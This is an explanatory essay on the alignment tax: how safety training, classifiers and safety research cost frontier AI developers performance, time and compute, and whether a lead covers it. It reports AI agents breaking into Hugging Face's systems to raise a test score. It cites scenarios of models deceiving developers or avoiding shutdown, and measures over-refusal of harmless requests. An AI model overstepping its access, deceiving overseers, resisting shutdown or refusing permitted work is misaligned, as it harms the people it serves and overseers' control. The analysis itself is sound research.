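# The size of the alignment tax and whether a leading AI developer can pay it

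## What the alignment tax is and how it links a lead to safety

The alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is the money, time, or capability a developer gives up by building an AI system safely instead of building the most capable system it could without that care. AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. The tax matters because AI companies compete. A company that spends four months making a model safe gives its rivals four months to catch up. Whether it can do this and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead and the size of the tax.

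Roofers face something similar. A roofer can mend a small roof from a ladder in a day. Scaffolding is safer, but it adds a hire charge and another day, and the customer gets the same roof. The charge and the extra day are the tax on working safely. A roofer with plenty of work booked will hardly notice it, but one bidding against somebody who uses only a ladder may lose the job.

A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the most capable in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up most of its knowledge this way, but it is awkward to use because it has learned to continue text rather than help the person who typed it. Later training, which many developers call "post-training", makes it more helpful. People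 write examples of good answers and rate the model's own attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that rate well. Compute is the processing work that chips do. A developer needs it to train a model and again every time somebody uses the model.

OpenAI's InstructGPT is a small example of the tax. OpenAI made it by training its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. This training lowered the model's scores on some standard tests of question answering and translation, as Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalled in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. OpenAI recovered most of the lost points by mixing pretraining text into the instruction training.

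### From added time to a "tax"

The idea of an alignment tax predates the term. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* on the explanatory website Arbital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Yudkowsky compared two imaginary projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than one-in-four chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. The extra time goes into work the reckless project skips, such as building tools to inspect the system, running longer tests, and waiting for people to approve important steps. The careful project also has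 to build by hand some abilities that the reckless one gets by letting its AI improve itself.

The alignment tax is measured with ideas and resources held equal, so it compares a developer with itself. If a company trails its rivals because its researchers are worse or because it has fewer chips, that gap is not an alignment tax, even if the company is also cautious.

The word "tax" came two years later. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the earliest known use is in a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The talk appeared in print in April 2020 as *Current work in AI alignment*. Christiano described a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". This definition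 is broader than Yudkowsky's, which covered only time.

Christiano also distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax* sets out. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them to coordinate. Or they can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Political work mostly helps with paying the tax, while technical research mostly helps reduce it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the tax applies to alignment and not to competence. That seems right, and it means that a measure of the tax should exclude money a developer would spend whether or not it cared about safety, such as money spent on making its model better at arithmetic.

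### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

Leike, writing around the end of 2022, divided the tax into a performance tax, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax.

A performance tax is capability lost because of safety measures. Leike thought it more natural to measure this tax by the extra compute the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to get back to its old test score than by the drop in the score itself. A model that must write two answers to every question and keep the better one uses twice the compute, a tax of 100 per cent. For a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40 per cent, though the figure is 30 per cent if one of the four is the answer the model would have written anyway. Since compute has a price, the tax can then be expressed in money.

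A development tax is the compute, staff and money that a developer spends on making a system safe. Leike's admittedly rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost. Leike doubted that this share would shrink as models grow, even though most of the effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. His reason was that a company that has invested more in a model has reason to put a larger team on aligning it.

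A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get a sufficiently safe system ready for use. Later training runs in sequence: staff collect prompts and sample answers, train the model on them, collect people's comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, use its predictions to train the main model, and test the result. Each step usually needs some debugging. The whole sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse much of its data and code and produce a fairly good model within three months.

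How large a tax a developer can bear depends on what the AI system is for. Where customers can easily change supplier, Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive. AI systems that do alignment research inside a company can bear a larger tax because they have no customers to lose. If such research would cost 1 per cent of the next model's development budget, a 1,000 per cent tax would raise that to 11 per cent. A rich company could afford this, provided that performance taxes do not compound from one generation of models to the next. In some circumstances, Leike could imagine accepting a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax. Delay is harder to tolerate, because if alignment research falls behind, companies would have to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

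The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already drawn parallel distinctions in *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020). A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if its makers can finish it no later than their rivals, or not much later.

The two sets match fairly well. A performance tax makes a system less performance-competitive, a development tax makes it less cost-competitive, and a time-to-deployment tax makes it less date-competitive. They match least well on running costs, which Kokotajlo counted under cost and Leike used to measure lost performance. Developers can either sell the weaker model at the old price or spend compute to restore its performance and charge more.

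The more important difference is the baseline. Leike compares the system with the model the same developer could have had without alignment, while Kokotajlo compares it with whatever rivals have. A company that starts far enough ahead can therefore pay the tax and remain competitive, which is the reason for thinking a lead might be good for safety.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that the importance of a system's completion date, cost and performance depends on the kind of competition. In one scenario, an AI project reaches a level of performance that sets off very rapid further gains, enough to give its owners control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer than its rival loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price, unless it started more than 100 days earlier. In another scenario, AI systems take over the world economy over decades, and cost and performance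 decide the outcome while the date is mostly irrelevant. A few months' lead is worth much less there, because a system that is permanently more expensive keeps losing customers long after the lead is gone. Kokotajlo tentatively hoped for a moderate competition over dates, with enough time to align AI systems but not enough for ruthless designs to outcompete all the others.

### When a lead can cover the tax

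Three quantities are enough to state the argument. The lead, L, is the number of months a named rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. The tax in months, T, is the alignment tax expressed as months of progress given up relative to that rival. Willingness to pay, w, is the share of its lead that the leader will spend on safety, a number between 0 and 1. The leader pays only if

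T ≤ w × L

Take an invented company that is 10 months ahead and will spend up to half of that. Its spendable lead is 5 months.

Suppose that safety delays the company by three days, or about 0.1 months. It would accept that delay regardless of its lead, as would a company at the back of the field. Read literally, the formula implies that a company with no lead would accept no delay, but almost any other motive would outweigh a delay of three days. When the tax is this close to zero, safety depends on someone finding the low-tax method and everyone else learning about it.

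If the tax is 4 months, a company with a 10-month lead can accept this delay and still be 6 months ahead. A company level with its rival would fall 4 months behind. Being ahead therefore helps safety when the tax is moderate, and people who want the most careful company to stay in the lead usually assume that it is, whether or not they say so.

If the tax is 40 months, the argument no longer holds. If the company takes the extra 40 months to align its system, its rival passes it and ends up 30 months ahead. If it doesn't, it stays ahead with an unsafe system. Either way, the most capable AI in the world is unsafe unless the rival is also being careful. In the extreme case, which the explainer *What is an alignment tax?* calls "Max Tax", nobody could ever finish an aligned system, no amount of compute would be enough to run it, or it would do nothing of value.

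If the tax is larger than the spendable lead but smaller than the whole lead, the company could pay it and stay ahead, but is unwilling to. For example, a company with a 10-month lead that will spend only 5 months of it won't pay a tax of 8 months, even though it would still be 2 months ahead. It would pay if its lead grew to 16 months at the same willingness, or if its willingness rose to w = 0.8 with the current lead.

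T is measured relative to a rival, so it can fall even if safety work takes just as long. If the rival must meet the same standard and loses the same four months, the leader gives up none of its lead over that rival, and T is close to zero. Coordination lowers T in this way. T therefore depends heavily on which rival is chosen for the comparison. If a government holds all its own companies to one standard, the lead that matters is the lead over foreign companies.

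Real proposals fit this scheme quite closely. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked plans by the political will behind them and the time each would make available. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which might allow ten years, and Plan B on action by the US government, which might allow one to three. In Plan C, a leading company uses the two to nine months it already has. Plan D has little more than a small internal team with limited compute, which is roughly what a w near zero looks like. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending an extra year or two on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He did not say that a shorter time would be useless. But if the time required is close to a year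 or two, a lead of two to nine months is too short, and the essay accordingly moves from what one company can do to coordination among companies and then among governments.

Amodei raised a difficulty for the middle case as well. A leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practice, but Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company that races to gain a ten-month lead so that it can use five of those months for safety may have brought the dangerous systems forward for everyone, and the inequality does not account for that.

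### What the argument takes for granted

Comparing the alignment tax with a lead assumes that the tax can be stated in months. Delay is already measured in months, but converting money and lost performance into months requires some estimate of how fast the rival is improving. The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, driven mainly by recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. The tax may also recur. Leike distinguished alignment work that every generation of models needs afresh from a single discovery that would work at any scale. If a company with a 10-month lead spends 4 extra months on alignment for every new model and its rival spends none, its lead falls to 6 months, then to 2, and the third model puts it behind.

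The leader must also know how large the tax is, and Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect people to guess too low. He recalled an old experiment in which students gave indistinguishable answers whether they were asked for a best-case or an average-case forecast, and actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts. Also, engineers who don't know which part of a new system will fail have to strengthen all of it, so the tax includes many precautions that turn out to have been unnecessary. A company that estimates the tax at 3 months when it is really 12 will stop too early, sincerely believing it has done enough.

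The leader also has to choose to pay the alignment tax. The standard reason to doubt that it will is the one in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, but all do worse if all press on than if all hold back. The article followed an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". So leaders do sometimes stop, at least after a serious incident. *Distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap*, which plans for a leader 1 to 12 months ahead, nevertheless assumes a company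 that is biased towards proceeding and will accept a large chance of an AI takeover to improve its chances of winning. Amodei, by contrast, describes Anthropic as giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. A chief executive's word is weak evidence of this. A training delay, such as the one at Anthropic that Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is stronger evidence because the company loses time.

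Finally, spending the lead has to result in adequate safety, and a company could spend all of it in good faith without achieving that. The tax paid is what a developer now spends, while the tax required is what adequate safety would cost. The T in the inequality has to be the tax required, but almost everything that companies can report about themselves is the tax paid. For example, Leike's fall from nine months to three looks like a tax on its way to zero. But Leike also warned that at some point more capable models can't be aligned with the same techniques, in particular once they do work that people struggle to evaluate, and that speeding up the existing process doesn't help with this. The AI 2040 roadmap states that the leader it imagines has too few resources available for safety to achieve a high degree of it.

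### Alignment costs and misuse costs

Safety budgets usually cover misuse as well as alignment. Amodei's essays list misuse, such as using AI to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, separately from the loss of control over AI systems. The Hugging Face break-in was a loss of control, since the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In a case of misuse, the model may do exactly what its user asks, and the fault lies with the user. To prevent loss of control, Amodei pointed to careful training, ways of looking inside a model, and a willingness to hold it back. For misuse, he pointed to safeguards and testing them.

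Published evidence often conflates the tax from content rules with the tax from alignment, meaning getting a model to try to do what its developers want. One of Leike's examples of a performance tax is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative restrictions, which made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and were more widely adopted, although Leike cautioned that the products differed in several other ways. Even if the restrictions caused the difference in adoption, this would be evidence about the tax from content rules and very little evidence about the tax from alignment.

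A company's total spending on safety is therefore likely to overstate what it spends on alignment. But alignment work and safeguards against misuse both use up the same lead. If the invented company uses 3 of its 5 spendable months on safeguards against misuse, it has 2 left for alignment and can no longer cover an alignment tax of 4 months.

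## What safety training costs in model performance

Most of the measured evidence on the alignment tax is about the performance tax, and nearly all of it comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers test a model on the same tasks before and after safety training, and the tax is the first score minus the second. If a model answers 70 per cent of a set of science questions correctly before the training and 66 per cent afterwards, the tax is 4 percentage points. If the score goes up, the tax is negative, which researchers call an "alignment bonus".

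*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax in exactly this way. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only losses, so a model whose score rises has a tax of zero. Because test scores vary by chance, averaging this measure over many models will show a tax even where the training had no effect.

The model before safety training is only a stand-in for the proper comparison, which is the most capable system the developer could have built without that training. The developer might have used the same time and chips to make the model better at mathematics, and a before-and-after test doesn't measure that loss. Such a test can also combine separate effects. Teaching a raw pretrained model to answer questions can raise its scores, while teaching it to refuse dangerous requests lowers them, so an experiment that starts from the raw model measures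 only the sum of the two.

Standard tests consist of harmless questions with known answers. They won't show that a model now refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, although its users will notice. Small differences in scores are also often noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

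### The alignment bonus

In the first experiments, alignment lowered performance in some cases and raised it in others. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used only a prompt to align Anthropic's models. They wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each task. On two sets of programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt than without it, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) On Lambada, a language test, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend much on model size, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more than the prompt did. Askell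 and colleagues cautioned that methods more intensive than prompting might still reduce performance.

The next year, some of the same researchers tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, the heavier training on predicted human preferences that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that small models became worse at a wide range of tests. On whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities, the paper's answer is "an almost-categorical no". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models improved when questions came without worked examples and did as well as before when questions came with them. The training also improved the programming of models that already specialised in code.

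"Bonus" is a fair description of the measured result, but the training started from raw pretrained models, so the bonus includes whatever a model gains from learning what a question is asking for. Worked examples convey much of the same information, and the bonus disappeared when the questions included them, so I suspect this learning explains a good part of the bonus.

Training for harmlessness also made models less helpful, though it did not lower their test scores. A model trained to predict only which responses people find helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which ones they find harmless, and vice versa. Bai and colleagues also warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, a warning that applies to most of the research since.

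OpenAI's results with InstructGPT, published a month earlier, were more mixed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found losses in reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the training to recover them did not make people like the answers any less. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time, and even preferred those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The same training made the model worse at some academic tests and much better at what customers were asking for, so whether it was a tax or a bonus overall depends on how much weight each gets.

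Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked performance losses during training. They used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and took baseline scores after it had learned to follow instructions, which removes one source of the bonus. As the model's answers earned higher ratings, its translation and reading comprehension steadily worsened, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites old abilities while learning something new. Bai and colleagues had suggested that larger models suffer less from it.

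Lin and colleagues then compared remedies, such as stopping the training early or penalising large changes to the model. These preserved ability but lowered ratings somewhat. The best compromise was to average the model's parameters from before and after the feedback training. With equal weights, a parameter that was 0.2 before and 0.6 after becomes 0.4. On two of three benchmarks, averaging worked better than replaying pretraining text, even when the replay used four times as much pretraining text as feedback data.

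### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Much larger losses appeared in reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax* (March 2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues tested three open 32-billion-parameter models: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. All three came from the same non-reasoning model, Qwen-32B-instruct, but had learned reasoning from different training data.

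Huang and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 safety examples, going through them five times. They did this separately with two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed passage of thinking and a flat refusal. SafeChain has long passages of reasoning instead. To measure ability they used AIME24, which is 30 problems from a mathematics competition, GPQA, which is science questions at doctoral level, and MATH500, another mathematics test. To measure safety they asked 1,000 harmful questions and had another model count the harmful answers. The results for s1.1-32B, in per cent, were:

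| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the ordinary model it was built from. Training with SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the ordinary model.

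For the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported ability only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, or two of the 198 questions, perhaps because SafeChain's examples came from a closely related DeepSeek model. But the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The trade-off was worst for LIMO-32B, which lost 8 points with SafeChain while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent.

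Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. But the LIMO result suggests that at least some of the loss doesn't come from making the model safer, since the model lost 8 points without becoming any safer. The DirectRefusal method was crude. It took ten minutes on eight chips and trained a model that was good at long reasoning to imitate very short reasoning.

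### Better methods, smaller losses

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that safety training hurt performance because the text used to train the model was unlike its own. They had the model rephrase each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the results. If a rephrasing rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original example instead.

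Xie and colleagues tested rephrased examples on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Ordinary training on DirectRefusal cut its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. With the rephrased examples, accuracy fell only to 48.7 per cent, so about three quarters of the loss had come from the wording. The average safety score was 96.3 per cent with rephrasing, 99.5 per cent with the original wording and 38.3 per cent with no safety training. Rephrasing also raised accuracy from 21.1 to 42.3 per cent with a second dataset, R1-ACT, but only from 40.7 to 44.1 per cent with a third, STAR-1, whose original examples had reduced accuracy less. Even with rephrasing, accuracy was 9 to 16 points lower than before safety training. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, apparently because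 it could already recognise such requests.

Another approach works on the training steps themselves. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each with a direction. Suppose that a safety step goes three units east and one unit south, and that reasoning improves towards the north. The southward unit harms reasoning. Deleting it leaves a step of three units east, which keeps most of the safety gain and, if the step is small, leaves reasoning roughly as it was. If s is the safety step and r is the direction that improves reasoning, the corrected step is

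s − (s·r / |r|²) r

whenever s·r is negative, meaning that the two conflict. Sun, Liu and colleagues use this rule, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues use a close relative of it. The guarantee is only approximate, and it covers only the abilities that the researchers thought to include in r.

The conflict between reasoning and safety may be fairly small. According to *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), the internal directions associated with correct reasoning and with refusal point slightly away from each other in two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their average cosine is about −0.13, which corresponds to an angle of about 97 degrees, where 90 would mean unrelated and 180 directly opposed. But the opposition is consistent across the middle and later layers of both models, so it is probably not due to chance.

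Sun, Liu and colleagues combined the corrected steps with several other changes. They mixed mathematics and programming problems into the safety training, chose problems of moderate difficulty, and used reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards". For mathematics, that means checking the final answer. For safety, another model grades the reasoning and the answer separately against written guidelines. They applied the method to three reasoning models from DeepSeek, with these average scores in per cent:

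| Model size | General ability, before and after | Safety, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 → 47.4 | 31.0 → 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 → 73.8 | 65.8 → 94.3 |

The changes in ability are too small to mean much, because a single problem on AIME24, one of the five tests, moves the average by two thirds of a point. The 7-billion-parameter model did lose 6 points on one of the programming tests, which the average doesn't show, but that is still far smaller than the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost. Even standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward, which Sun, Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, reduced performance by only about 1 to 4 points.

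Safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the ability scores did not measure. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 per cent of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and after safety training it refused 48 per cent. Adding harmless requests to the training brought this down to 22 per cent but lowered the safety score by 3 points.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier in a model's development, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. In each test scenario, the model chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent,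 and from 40 to 6 per cent on topics they did not cover. Much of the difference remained after ordinary later training.

The average score across seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when the synthetic documents were used throughout pretraining, and to 47 per cent when they were added only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. That seems reasonable for the late additions but a bit generous for the full version, which lost 11 points on each of two tests. They trained each version only once, at about 20,000 chip-hours a run, so nobody knows how much scores would differ between identical runs.

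### From small open models to the frontier

The large losses all come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whose final training stage used only safety examples. Frontier developers train their models differently. Huang and colleagues described their two-stage procedure as a simplification, and noted that the final stage of DeepSeek's R1 training aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes training on examples that reason about the company's refusal policy, followed by reinforcement learning on both harmless and harmful requests.

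Anthropic has moved some alignment training earlier in the training process. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the developer's specification of how the model should behave, between pretraining and the usual alignment training. Anthropic has also trained Claude on documents about its constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The company reported that the improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. The post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* argues that this training is essentially Tice and colleagues' method in commercial use.

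Evidence from larger models is limited. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent, while a score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38 to 73 per cent. According to *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment*, training 120-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's constitution did not reduce their capabilities, but the gain in alignment did not persist when the models faced pressure or conflict. This method may have had no alignment tax partly because it achieved little.

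*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and ranks three reasoning models as the safest. So a model can reason well and still reliably refuse harmful requests. The comparison can't show how much better those three models might have performed without safety training.

Frontier developers are well placed to measure how safety training affects performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes "helpful-only" versions of the model, which lack the harmlessness training. The company tested them for dangerous capabilities alongside versions with broad safety training. Giving both kinds the same general tests would directly measure harmlessness training's effect on performance. However, developers' 2026 publications mostly cover their methods and the resulting gains in safety, and public comparisons of general ability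 are hard to find. Even this comparison would leave out part of the alignment tax, because a helpful-only model has already been trained to do what its users want.

A more serious limit is that these experiments, apart from the work on alignment pretraining and midtraining, mainly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is about preventing misuse. Some of the requests are not very harmful. One example in *Safety Tax* asks for the f-word in Spanish. The original s1.1-32B worked out the answer. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got it wrong. A small performance loss from refusal training is weak evidence that the loss would also be small when training a model to be honest about work that nobody can check.

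### Law or artefact?

The large losses seem to come from crude methods. The same 7-billion-parameter model lost 39 points or 9 depending on who had worded the examples, and reinforcement learning on mixed data brought the average loss in similar-sized models close to zero. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list other possible causes of a measured tax, including poorly chosen data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the tests, all of which a developer can improve. Ulurmak and Kurban concluded that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, and does not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. With the better methods, models lose roughly 0 to 4 points on average, and much of that range is within the noise.

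Unnecessary refusals may be harder to eliminate. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about lethal doses, and if the wording is identical, no training method will let the model distinguish them. It will sometimes have to refuse the nurse or help the poisoner. This problem comes from preventing misuse, so it would remain even if alignment itself did not reduce performance.

The estimate of 0 to 4 points also applies only to the degree of safety that these methods achieved. After all their training, Tice and colleagues' best models still chose the misaligned action about 9 per cent of the time on simple two-option questions. Making them adequately safe could reduce performance by much more.

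## What safeguards, monitoring and safety research cost in compute and staff

A model can be expensive to make safe even if safety training doesn't lower its test scores. Its developer has to pay researchers, test the model, monitor its work, and filter its inputs and outputs. The developer pays some of these costs once per model and others every time someone uses it. Leike would have counted the compute for filters as a performance tax, because it makes each answer more expensive. But filters run on the same chips as everything else, so it makes sense to count their cost with the development tax.

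### Safety research

Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute for safety research between 13 and 20 July 2026. It released the figure that September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes statistics that all frontier developers could report. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

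The 6 per cent is probably an underestimate. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic did not count work that improves both safety and capability as safety research, and left out the compute for its safety classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Safety research also generally needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Someone who spends a month reading a model's transcripts uses few chips but draws a full salary, so safety's share of Anthropic's staff could be well above 6 per cent. However, the figure covers a single week, and Anthropic measured it itself. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators to check such numbers.

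凤凰网 also reported that, by Anthropic's count, safety accounted for about 12 per cent of AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 per cent as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute.

The 6 per cent for safety research is a lot of money. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 per cent of its compute spending, according to company accounts cited in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). If most of the rest went on R&D, safety research used roughly $400 million of compute in three months, nearly as much as the $433 million Anthropic spent on all compute in 2023.

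Any figure for safety's share of compute or staff depends on what counts as safety work. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning might help catch deception and might also help the developer build a more capable model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful work as capability research, because companies under a limit on such research would have reason to relabel it as safety. Anthropic follows much the same principle in its own count. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids the question by proposing a minimum share of compute for safety and having auditors check that companies publish nearly all the code and results it produces, which would make capability work harder to hide there.

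Audits also have limits. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to measure capability research, which takes 66 per cent of compute in their example of an unrestricted company, but much less useful for checking a safety share of about 6 per cent.

In the best-known pledge by another developer, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. Josh You found that OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling every year. If its stock of compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 7 per cent of the stock a year later and under 1 per cent after three years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Leike, who had led it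 with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that safety and ethical use should get no less than a third of the money for AI R&D, much more than either company's figure. Anthropic's 6 per cent is less than a fifth of the share they asked for, although the comparison is inexact because Anthropic's figure is a share of compute rather than budget.

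### Filters on inputs and outputs

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Strictly speaking, they are meant to prevent misuse rather than to align the model, but they have the best public cost figures of any safeguard, and those figures changed a great deal in a year.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers* describes the increase as not statistically significant. The 2026 version adds only about 1 per cent to compute, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional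 Classifiers++*, compared the old design with three newer ones:

| System | Compute cost (old design = 100) | Live requests refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.038 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| A probe inside the model, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050 |

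The final design uses the least compute because it reuses work the model has already done. A probe is a simple formula applied to the numbers that a model computes while writing its answer. In a worked example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or piece of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the classifier. Newer, more efficient classifiers also saved money. None of these changes made the filters easier to get past in testing.

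In a like-for-like comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the new design refused about a third fewer requests than the old one, 0.05 per cent of live traffic against 0.073 per cent. They also set the new rate beside an older figure of 0.38 per cent, which suggests a reduction of almost nine tenths. The two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer requests than the new design. Some of the refused requests must have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals is lower than any of these figures.

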